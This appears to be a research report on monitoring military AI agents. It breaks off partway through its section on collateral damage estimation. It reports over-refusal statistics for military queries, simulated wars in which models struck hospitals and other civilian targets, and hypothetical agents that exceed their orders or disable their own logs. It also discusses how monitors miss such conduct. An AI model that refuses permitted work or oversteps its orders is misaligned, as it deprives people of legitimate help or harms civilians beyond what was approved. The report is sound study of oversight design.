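# Monitoring military AI agents by the predicted effects of their actions

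## Military AI agents, monitors and the rules for attacks

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. It may call software tools, send orders or type commands into a computer. A chatbot that only answers questions about a power grid would become an agent if it were connected to the grid's controls and told to keep the voltage steady. A monitor is a person or system that reviews an agent's proposed or completed actions and can allow, hold, refer or stop them. It might be a shift supervisor, a list of forbidden commands, or a second AI model that checks everything the agent does.

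In civilian work, monitors commonly look for signs of trouble such as deleted files, disabled security software and attempts to break into someone else's machine. Armed forces are now developing agents whose job is to do these things. An agent ordered to shut down an enemy's air-defence network will attack computers, so a monitor that raises the alarm at every attack is useless. The monitor has to detect attacks that hit the wrong network or go further than anyone approved. One proposal is to forecast what each action would do, compare the forecast with approved limits before the action goes ahead, and check it against the actual damage afterwards. The US military already does much of this for air strikes. How far the method can be applied to AI agents depends partly on what armed forces use them for.

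### Systems that advise commanders

Most publicly known military AI systems produce advice. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) uses the term "AI decision support system" for software that gathers many kinds of data, extracts what a particular user needs, and automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision. Its examples include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System.

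Maven is the best documented of these. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon initiative, and its main builder is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* outlines a targeting task on the platform. Image-recognition models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. The user picks a target, and the software proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. The user compares these forces by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the strike from the same screen and watches its effects through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

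Language models, which came later, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first language model used this way in Maven. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude, including in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded with a designation that requires its vendors to remove Claude from their military products, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

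Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The most quoted measure of the software's effect comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This compares exercises with a real invasion, so it probably overstates the gain, but even a much smaller gain would be large.

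In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a tool that uses AI agents. According to its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". They count as agents under the definition above because they search, read and compile step after step. Their work ends with a list of options, and the department states that the tool "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is the department's own description, not the result of an outside test.

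The department's use of agents is also growing well beyond this project. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a department intelligence security official who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but conceded that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

A person's approval can be the only step between an AI system's advice and an attack. Palantir representatives told Janes in May 2026 that parts of the company's platform can run automatically to the point where a person approves a target and the software connects everything else, from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval on a phone or tablet. The military customer decides how much of the rest to automate, within the law. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that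 human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Agents that act

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that since the 1980s the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch that mode on. Those systems apply rules that engineers wrote for one narrow job. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, works out its own steps for a task, and nobody can tell in advance what they will be.

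The clearest public plans for these newer agents come from the US Army and concern computer networks. Project Griffin aims to build agents that take in data from the Army's network sensors and automatically act against intruders, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). An Army official quoted in the article worried that adversaries could attack the agents themselves. Army Cyber Command already uses some agents in network operations, and one of its task forces has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

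The same command plans to use AI agents for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) gives details from documents written for possible contractors on a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The programme's agents would find their own way through an adversary's computer systems, identify targets and "neutralize" them, which could mean "disabling the threat completely or temporarily", or deleting it. ECHOTRIBBLE is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. It is still in development, and there is no public evidence that the Army has used it against anyone. It illustrates the monitoring problem clearly, because an agent that does this job properly will do almost everything that an ordinary security monitor is meant to catch.

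There is less public evidence about the use of AI in strikes with bombs and missiles. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign in Iran, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes both statements but cautions that it was unclear how, or how much, US forces were using Maven. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also found the degree of human oversight unclear. The public evidence on physical strikes therefore shows software advising and people approving, but much about how this works is not public.

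Policy is moving towards more autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The pace of strikes in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Defense One (2026), citing military fact sheets and statements, reported that the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets on its first day. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters in charge, put the total at about 6,000 after 13 days in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and at more than 13,000 by April 6 in a later edition. The rate fell from over 1,000 targets on the first day to around 420 a day over the next twelve days, and then to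 around 280 a day.

CSIS writes that Maven helped with the first day's strikes and that the tempo was ten times what was possible before the system existed. The software's share of the increase is hard to know because the campaign also had a very large force of bombers, fighters and ships.

Planners had presumably worked through many of the opening targets long before the strikes, so nobody had to judge each one in 86 seconds, even though a thousand targets in a day averages out to that rate. *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning that they appeared once aircraft were already in the air. These matter more for monitoring, because there were more than 100 a day for 38 days, each with little time for anyone to estimate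 what a strike would do.

An April ceasefire interrupted the campaign, and the Pentagon says Operation Epic Fury ended on May 5 (LaPorta, 2026, *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*). Fighting continued after that, and on July 23 US forces completed a 13th consecutive night of strikes (Singh, 2026, *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*). By early December the main American effort was a naval blockade, which President Trump described as working "without even using major force" in a post quoted in CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

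### How US forces plan a strike

US doctrine, set out in Joint Publication 3-60, divides targeting into six phases. In the first, the commander sets objectives and gives guidance on what attacks should achieve. In the second, target development, intelligence staff work out what each object is and what it does for the enemy, check that it is a lawful target, and rank it against the others. Planners estimate harm mainly in the third phase, capabilities analysis. They match the target with weapons likely to produce the damage they want, and they carry out collateral damage estimation (CDE), the US procedure for estimating before a strike how much it would harm civilians and civilian objects. In the fourth phase, the commander decides and assigns forces. In the fifth, units plan and carry out the missions, and confirm as they go that the target is still what the planners took it to be. In the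 sixth, combat assessment, analysts estimate the physical and functional damage to the target, which is called battle damage assessment (BDA), and determine what unintended damage the attack did, which is called collateral damage assessment. Both inform the decision whether to strike again.

For a dynamic target, staff do most of this work in the fifth phase. They have to identify the target, choose a weapon and estimate the harm while the aircraft waits.

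The cycle already includes a forecast before the action and a check after it, so it is a useful model for monitoring agents. Both steps may now involve AI. RUSI lists collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments among the targeting tasks that AI tools can support or perform. If an agent proposes a strike and related software forecasts the harm, one bad record can make both the proposal and the forecast wrong. According to RUSI, faulty historical data appears to explain the US strike on a school in Minab.

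Lawyers also take part. In an outline by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, which Defense One (2026) reproduced in a separate article, a lawyer tells the commander the consequences of various strikes before staff draw up the war plan.

### The law on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, but it accepts in its military manual that distinction, precautions and proportionality are obligations.

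Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against the military ones. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which counts an attack as indiscriminate if the expected civilian harm would be excessive "in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires precautions from people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to call off an attack lasts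 until the weapon lands, or for as long as anyone can still stop it.

Because the rule refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee at the time, not on the outcome. Suppose a commander orders a strike on an ammunition store at night, after careful surveillance has shown the building next door to be empty, and the strike kills a family that moved in that evening. Their deaths do not make the attack disproportionate. But a commander who expects forty civilian deaths for a trivial gain and attacks anyway breaks the rule, even if the bomb fails to explode and nobody is hurt.

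A commander can plead ignorance of an attack's likely effects only up to a point. In the Galić case of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected. Under that test, a commander who ignored the surveillance could not claim that the effects were unexpected.

The law already judges an attack partly by its predicted effects, which is a point in favour of monitors that do the same. But a forecast of civilian deaths covers only one side of the proportionality test. The deaths must be weighed against the military advantage, and no formula determines when they are excessive. A low forecast also does not make a target lawful. Forces may not bomb an empty school that no army is using, even if a forecast of zero casualties is correct, because the school is still a civilian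 object.

### Two ways to judge an action

Appearance-based monitoring evaluates an action by its wording, its type or its resemblance to known bad behaviour. For example, it might block any command that erases a disk. Consequence-based monitoring evaluates an action by its predicted effects in the world. This requires an effect model, which is any table, formula, simulation or trained model that predicts those effects.

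Developers of a monitor for military AI agents have to decide whether it should judge an action by how the command looks or by a forecast of its effects. The two methods can give different results for the same command. A command to erase a disk looks the same whether the disk belongs to an enemy radar station or a hospital, and a routine-looking command to switch off a substation may do more harm than erasing either disk. A forecast could distinguish these cases, provided that the effect model includes what the disk holds and what the substation powers. No armed force has publicly described a fielded monitor that forecasts the effects of an AI agent's actions and holds the agent to approved limits.

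## What a monitor can and cannot tell from the appearance of an action

Orders to bomb a building can be as hard to tell apart as commands to erase a disk. Bombing an enemy barracks may well be lawful, while knowingly bombing a working hospital that no fighters are using is a war crime, but the two orders can differ only by a few digits in the coordinates. Even correct coordinates may not settle whether a strike is lawful, because a barracks that the enemy abandoned last month may now shelter families.

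A monitor can therefore learn very little from violent wording in war, but developers of civilian AI have often trained their models to treat it as a warning sign. In 2023 some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this request as a common test of over-refusal and says such refusals have since become less prominent. The problem returns in military work, where violent words are often meant literally and the request is still legitimate.

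### How language models react to military requests

Most of the evidence comes from tests of when models refuse requests. A model that refuses a request on safety grounds is treating it as improper, so these tests give some idea of how a similar model would perform as a monitor. The evidence is indirect, since a developer would give a monitor its own instructions.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on three sets of military queries. US Army veterans wrote the most trustworthy set, 221 queries, without AI. A language model generated another 1,047 queries across 62 categories, and three models produced 1,500 variations on the veterans' queries. The researchers wanted queries that soldiers would often ask, but they also chose ones that models were likely to refuse.

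On the veterans' set, refusal rates ran from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and 23 of the 31 models refused more than half the queries. Rates ran from 24.1% to 98.9% on the model-generated set and from 8.9% to 84.7% on the variations. Turning on reasoning mode raised Grok 4.1 Fast's refusal rate on the veterans' set from 41.6% to 83.3%. Because the researchers picked queries that models were likely to refuse, these figures do not measure how often models would refuse a soldier's ordinary requests. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable.

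The researchers first asked a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not, and it marked many complete answers as refusals or evasions. Usually the content had triggered the judge's own safety behaviour, and it then misunderstood its task. The researchers fixed this by searching each response for phrases such as "I can't" and sending only the matches to the judge. A language model that monitors a military agent could fail in the same way, by reacting to the subject of the agent's work. The same fix would be harder to apply there, because misconduct, unlike refusal, does not tend to contain stock phrases.

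A civilian study of computer security, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), found a similar sensitivity to subject matter. It analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. But the presence of particular words predicted refusals little better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them well, so the models were not simply matching keywords. Defending a computer resembles attacking one, and the models seem to have responded to the prompts' general resemblance to harmful requests.

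Telling the models that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by stating that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. Part of this gap may arise because people mention authorisation more often when a task is sensitive, but refusals still fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed the statements and kept the tasks the same. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. That association is reasonable, because anyone can claim to have permission. A monitor should check for permission in a record that neither the agent nor its user can edit.

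The same lack of information affects safeguards in real military deployments. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it would run classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, to help verify that nobody uses its systems to direct autonomous weapons or cross its other red lines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked this approach in a leaked memo quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He argued that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human is in the loop or whether the data it analyses comes from Americans, and that users can often get round its safeguards just by giving it false information about the data. Amodei was criticising a competitor during a bitter dispute, and later apologised for the memo, according to Fortune (2026). His technical point is still sound,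 because a request to rank ten targets reads the same whether an officer will review the list or a drone will act on it. OpenAI's other safeguards, such as running the models only in the cloud and involving its own cleared staff, could supply some of the missing information.

### Why studies of refusal disagree

Other tests have found far fewer refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules. Only six models refused any questions, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%.

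Much of the difference between the two refusal rates comes from the questions. Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand to avoid violence, because they wanted to measure how well models followed military rules without triggering oversensitive filters. FitzGerald and colleagues looked for queries that would trigger those filters. A multiple-choice question about when a unit may open fire also resembles an exam, whereas many soldiers' requests are for help with the job itself. Even in the ARMOR test, terms like "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of the few refusals. Neither figure shows how often models refuse military work in general.

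*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two. It had nine models draft a plan as the commander in each of 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, and three AI judges voted on whether each plan complied. Refusal rates ranged from 0.7% to 18.4%.

Li and colleagues' results give mixed support to their conclusion that a model's tendency to refuse has nothing to do with how lawful its plans are. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the scenarios and scored 92.0% on legal compliance, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3% and scored 85.0%. Across all nine models, however, refusal and compliance rise together, with a correlation of about 0.7, largely because the three smallest models almost never refused and scored very poorly on compliance. There is no such link among the three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic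 and Google, but three models are too few to settle the question.

The regional pattern is better evidence that refusals depend on something other than law. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence and humanitarian dilemmas were comparable. The researchers had removed country names, so the models were presumably reacting to other details that identified the conflict. A monitor with this pattern of refusals would delay lawful operations in one region and allow unlawful ones in another.

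### Judging models by the targets they choose

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) scored the targets that models chose in a simulated air war, whereas a refusal test scores what a model is willing to discuss. Each simulation had six fictional nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn a nation could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds were on military targets such as airbases, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" infrastructure such as railway stations, which serves both civilians and armed forces.

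Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 for each model. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in 66.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7%. These models are now old, and Drinkall acknowledges that the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were strikes. The results are more useful for comparing the models than for predicting what any of them would do in a war.

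As the scoring method shows, a monitor can identify a strike on a hospital from the type of target, provided that somebody has correctly labelled the building. The type of target is much less help with a railway station, because the law has no middle category for dual-use objects. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a station is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the attack must be proportionate.

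To compare the harm, Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed casualty figure based on past strikes: 10 for a power facility, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The figure for a station is the same at rush hour as at three in the morning. Military targets have no casualty figure, so a strike on a command bunker beneath a block of flats would add nothing to a model's score. Drinkall presents the figures only as rough indicators for comparing models. A monitor judging a particular strike would need to know who was likely to be in or near the building at the time.

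### Why most alarms would be false

Even in these simulations, strikes on civilian targets were a small share of the models' actions. Llama 3.1, the worst of the three, averaged 3.47 such strikes per run of up to 252 actions. When misconduct is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 10,000 destructive actions during a campaign and that 10 of them are improper. A crude monitor that flags 95% of destructive actions, whether proper or not, would raise 9,500 alarms. On average, 9.5 of those alarms, or 0.1%, would be correct. The share of improper actions among all 10,000 is also 0.1%, so reviewing the flagged actions would be no better than reviewing actions chosen at random.

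Now suppose a much better monitor flags 90% of improper actions and only 5% of proper ones. It catches 9 of the 10 improper actions, but it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 proper ones. Only 1.8% of the roughly 509 alarms are correct, so the reviewer still meets about 55 false alarms for every real one. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 85 hours, and someone who has just dismissed 50 in a row may well dismiss the next without much thought.

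For half its alarms to be correct while it still caught nine improper actions, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine of the 9,990 proper ones, or fewer than one in a thousand. None of the tests above suggests that a language model can do this by reading the text of military orders. A monitor that uses forecasts would need a similarly low rate of false alarms to be worth a reviewer's time.

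### Checks that need no forecast

Some orders are recognisably unlawful from their appearance alone, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and models are fairly good at spotting these. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which most models refused more than 90% of requests that broke the law of war. It also warns that this behaviour is fragile and may not last through long conversations or in agents with more autonomy. If an agent drifts into misconduct, its actions are also unlikely to look as plainly unlawful as those requests.

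Checks against records are more dependable. A monitor can check whether an authorized person approved the action, whether the target is on a no-strike list, and whether the agent may use this tool on this network. It can also look for protected emblems, such as a red cross on a roof. Checking coordinates against a list takes a fraction of a second. If the records are accurate, these checks also raise few false alarms, because a properly planned strike already has an approval on file.

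The US military has the records for some of this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires each regional command to maintain a no-strike list for its area in a single national database. But a list only protects people if someone consults it, as the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on October 3, 2015, showed. General John Campbell's *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) sets out what investigators found.

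Afghan forces had asked for air support against a building they believed insurgents occupied. The American gunship had taken off early for another emergency, without the no-strike information for Kunduz. When its crew entered the correct coordinates, the aircraft's degraded targeting system pointed them to an open field. They looked for the nearest large building and found one that roughly matched the description they had. It was a trauma centre run by Doctors Without Borders, which had sent the centre's coordinates to US forces four days earlier. At night the crew could see no sign that the building was a hospital.

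One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the hospital was on it. The attack killed 30 people and injured 37. Investigators found that one of the failures that contributed was the lack of a single system for checking targets against the list. They also found that the ground commander who requested the strike had no authority to order it under the circumstances. The crew had misidentified the building from its appearance. An automatic check of either the coordinates or the commander's authority could have held the strike without an estimate of how many people were inside.

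Such checks can also catch misconduct that harms no civilian. Suppose an agent with orders to disable an enemy radar network also copies passwords from an ally's defence ministry, or turns off the log of its own commands. A forecast of civilian casualties would correctly be zero in both cases. Checking the agent's actions against a list of permitted networks and tools would expose either one immediately.

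Clear rules also help when an AI model does the checking. In a side test on 27 *WARBENCH* scenarios, AI judges wrongly judged 6.2% of lawful plans unlawful on average when they used the experts' checklists, compared with 20.0% when they relied on their own understanding of the law. With so few scenarios, the gap is only one or two plans per judge, so it needs a larger test.

Every check of this kind depends on its records. A no-strike list cannot protect a clinic that nobody has added to it, and an out-of-date entry can make a school look like a military site, as apparently happened at Minab. Failing to see an emblem proves little, because dust, darkness or rubble can hide one. An attack on a listed site is not always unlawful, since even a hospital can lose its protection if fighters launch attacks from it.

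Even with accurate records, a monitor that judges actions by their appearance would miss some of the worst cases. In one *WARBENCH* scenario, rebels hold a six-storey building that shares a courtyard with a maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 wounded people. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a plan that cited the law of war, kept the helicopters on the ground and banned tank fire at the building in case it collapsed onto the hospital. The plan also had snipers shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' trucks. According to Li and colleagues, those trucks were in the shared courtyard, and the burning fuel and ammunition would probably have caused the mass casualties that the plan was supposed to avoid. The trucks were military targets, the rifles were ordinary weapons and nobody was aiming at the hospital. A monitor would have had to predict where the fire would spread to find the fault.

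## How collateral damage is estimated before a strike

An analyst can follow the US procedure for estimating collateral damage without AI, using a satellite image, a ruler and a set of tables. The procedure is a good first example of an effect model because most of its assumptions are written down, so anyone can question them.

The main public source is CJCSI 3160.01, an instruction that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in February 2009. Part of the December 2015 version is also public. That version keeps the same five levels and the same formula, with changes based on experience in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and against Islamic State. The next version, 3160.01C, is classified, according to Defense Daily, and the text of a 2021 version is not public either. Today's procedure may therefore differ from the account below, which follows the 2009 method and notes what changed in 2015.

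### The five questions

The method starts from five questions that somebody must answer before an attack:

1. Is the target positively identified?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians is the attack likely to injure or kill?
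5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to make the decision?

Positive identification means reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful military target. The rest of the method depends on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2009 that most collateral damage incidents came from misidentified targets. In 2015 they reworded the method's first question because positive identification is not mainly the analyst's job. The analyst only confirms that the target has been identified, and stops if it hasn't.

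A monitor built on this method would have the same weakness. If a database listed a hospital as a barracks, the monitor would not count the patients, because the method leaves out people inside a purely military target.

The fifth question starts with the proportionality test. Who decides depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how forces may attack.

### From a weapon's effects to a hazard area

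To answer the second question, the analyst draws a boundary around the target and looks for anything civilian inside it. The distance from the target to the boundary, called the collateral effects radius, combines the reach of the weapon's harmful effects with the distance by which the weapon might miss.

A weapon can miss for two reasons. It may land away from the point it was aimed at, which is delivery error, or the target may not be exactly where the coordinates put it, which is target location error. The method expresses each error as the radius of a circle. Nine weapons in ten should land inside the delivery circle, and the target's true position should fall inside the location circle nine times in ten. The two combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

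total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

For hypothetical errors of 6 and 8 metres, the total is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. Adding them would give 14 metres, which is too high because the errors are rarely both at their largest in the same direction at once.

Specialists combine the total error with the reach of the weapon's effects and publish the resulting radii in tables for analysts to look up. To be cautious, the specialists round the values up and, for guided weapons, assume the least accurate guidance system that a given warhead might have. Even so, about one weapon in ten will land outside the error circle when everything works as it should.

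The analyst measures the radius from the edge of the target or from the aim point. The space inside is the collateral hazard area, where the risk to civilians or civilian objects exceeds a set level. At Levels 1 to 3, a person standing in the open in summer clothing outside this area should have less than a 10% chance of a serious or fatal wound. At Level 4, the standard is less than 1% structural damage to nearby civilian buildings. The standard changes because Level 4 normally requires a bomb to explode underground or inside the target, where earth or walls absorb most of the fragments. The method then assumes that civilians are indoors and that the main danger to them is a collapsing building.

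The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the 1% standard in two ways, sometimes as less than 1% damage to a structure and sometimes as a less than 1% probability of damage. A building that is certain to lose a few windows might meet the standard in the first sense but fail it in the second. Anyone turning the method into software would have to find out which meaning the tables use.

A 10% chance of a serious wound is also a substantial risk. If 50 people stood just outside the hazard area and each faced a risk just under 10%, nearly five would be seriously injured on average. The method would still rate the strike "low", though the true risk may be smaller because the tables are cautious. Staff can leave out this remaining risk when they explain the method. For example, a slide in the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) gives "no" for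 casualties at Levels 1 to 4 and "yes" at Level 5.

### The five levels

Each level ends in a rating of "low" or "high". If the rating is low, the analyst can normally stop. Otherwise, the analyst goes on to the next level, which uses more detailed information and puts more restrictions on the attack. An isolated radar station in a desert may be rated low at Level 1, which leaves analysts more time for targets in towns.

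The table shows the usual path for guided weapons.

| Level | What the analyst works out | What a "low" rating supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether anything civilian lies within one large radius that covers almost every conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Whether anything civilian lies within a radius for guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Whether a particular warhead and fuse setting would keep the hazard area clear | That warhead and setting, or a warhead with a smaller radius |
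| 4 | Whether nearby buildings would withstand the blast | The same, with the explosion underground or inside the target |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties to estimate | The attack as analysed, if the estimate is within the cutoff |

The Joint Chiefs call Level 1 the most important and complex step. The analyst confirms that the target has been identified and that the rules of engagement allow an attack, then searches the hazard area for homes, schools, clinics and other civilian objects. A building of any size counts unless it is clearly uninhabitable. The 2009 version required images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested the area had changed. Under the 2015 version, an analyst without an image from the past 90 days must explain the extra risk to the commander.

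Some targets need a casualty estimate whatever the analyst finds at Levels 2 to 4. These include dual-use targets and sites that could release toxic material or cause a flood or an uncontrollable fire. For such sites, the analyst needs other effect models. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency models toxic clouds, and the National Center for Medical Intelligence models contamination of air, water and soil. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs added the Naval Oceanographic Office, which estimates casualties from damaged dams and raised waterways. The analyst adds these agencies' figures to the total.

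A "low" rating applies only to the attack that the analyst studied. If a crew switches to a weapon with a larger damage radius, the rating no longer applies, even if the target is the same. A monitor would therefore need to store each rating with the conditions it was based on, and check that the agent's order still meets them.

The method also leaves room for judgement. At Level 4, the analyst may base the radius on the nearest building, the weakest one, or each building separately. Choosing the weakest can lead to a higher casualty estimate later. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to be consistent and explain their assumptions to the commander, but two competent analysts could still report different numbers for the same strike.

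When time is short, aircrew, forward observers or the controllers who direct air strikes can make a simpler "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded form of the method that can increase risk, and they do not normally allow it to include Level 4. They also say that the method should not be the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target.

### Calculating the casualty estimate

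Level 5 is where the analyst finally estimates how many people would be hurt. For each civilian building or outdoor area within reach of the weapon's effects, the formula is:

casualty estimate = (area ÷ 1,000 sq ft) × share affected × people per 1,000 sq ft × casualty factor

The analyst calculates a building's floor area by multiplying its length, width and number of floors, then estimates the share of it inside the hazard area in steps of 5%. The number of people comes from a table of building types, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious services.

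The casualty factor is the fraction of those people likely to become casualties, and is either 1.0 or 0.25. Outdoor areas always get 1.0. An indoor area gets 1.0 if any part of the building is within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

For example, a three-storey block of flats near an enemy command post might measure 60 feet by 40, giving it a total floor area of 7,200 square feet. Half of that floor space lies inside the hazard area, all of it in the outer half of the radius. In this example, the building holds 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 6 by night. These densities are invented because the tables in the public versions are blank.

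- Day: 7.2 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.8, which the analyst rounds up to 2.
- Night: 7.2 × 0.5 × 6 × 0.25 = 5.4, which the analyst rounds up to 6.

If the rules of engagement set a cutoff of 5, the daytime attack passes and the night attack needs higher approval. In the 2015 version, the standard way to record this is to rate the target "low" with the restriction "Day attack only".

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. If the analyst judges that 45% of the building is affected instead of 50%, the night estimate falls to 4.86, which rounds up to 5 and passes. If one corner of the building falls within the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor becomes 1.0. The night estimate then jumps to 22 and the daytime estimate rises to 8, so both fail. The method has only two casualty factors, so moving a wall by a foot can quadruple the estimate, even though it would not quadruple the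 actual number of injuries.

The population figures are another source of error. They reflect what people in a region usually do at a given time of day, not whether a particular family is at home. If surveillance gives a better count, the analyst should use that instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that this count is valid only while forces keep watching the site and maintain positive identification. An agent that used yesterday's count for tonight's attack would break this rule, even if it did the calculations correctly.

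For dual-use targets, the 2009 version counted everyone expected to be inside as a civilian casualty, even if the weapon would affect only a small part of the building. The 2015 version counts only people in the part within the weapon's radius. If 40 workers were spread evenly through a large factory and a quarter of it lay within the radius, the estimate would fall from 40 to 10. The newer rule is more realistic for a very large site, but it depends more on knowing where people are.

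The estimate covers both injuries and deaths, so an estimate of 6 means six people injured or killed. Comparing it with a death toll alone would make the method look more pessimistic than it is.

### What the number means

In a 2009 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against presenting a collateral damage estimate as an expected "casualty count" and stated that the method "does not predict the actual outcome of weapon employment". The 2015 version instead calls the result an estimate of the outcome, but repeats the warning that it is not a precise count.

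The method offers consistency. Analysts who make the same assumptions and use the same tables should get about the same number, so a commander can compare one strike with another. The 2009 training standards reflect this aim by requiring students to get within 10% of the approved answer on the casualty worksheet. This tests whether students can apply the formula, but not whether the formula is right.

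The worksheet also has no place for a range or a level of confidence. An estimate of 6 based on weeks of surveillance looks the same as one based on a regional average. Commanders are supposed to hear about the assumptions and uncertainties separately. A monitor that received only the final number would not have that information.

### The casualty cutoff value

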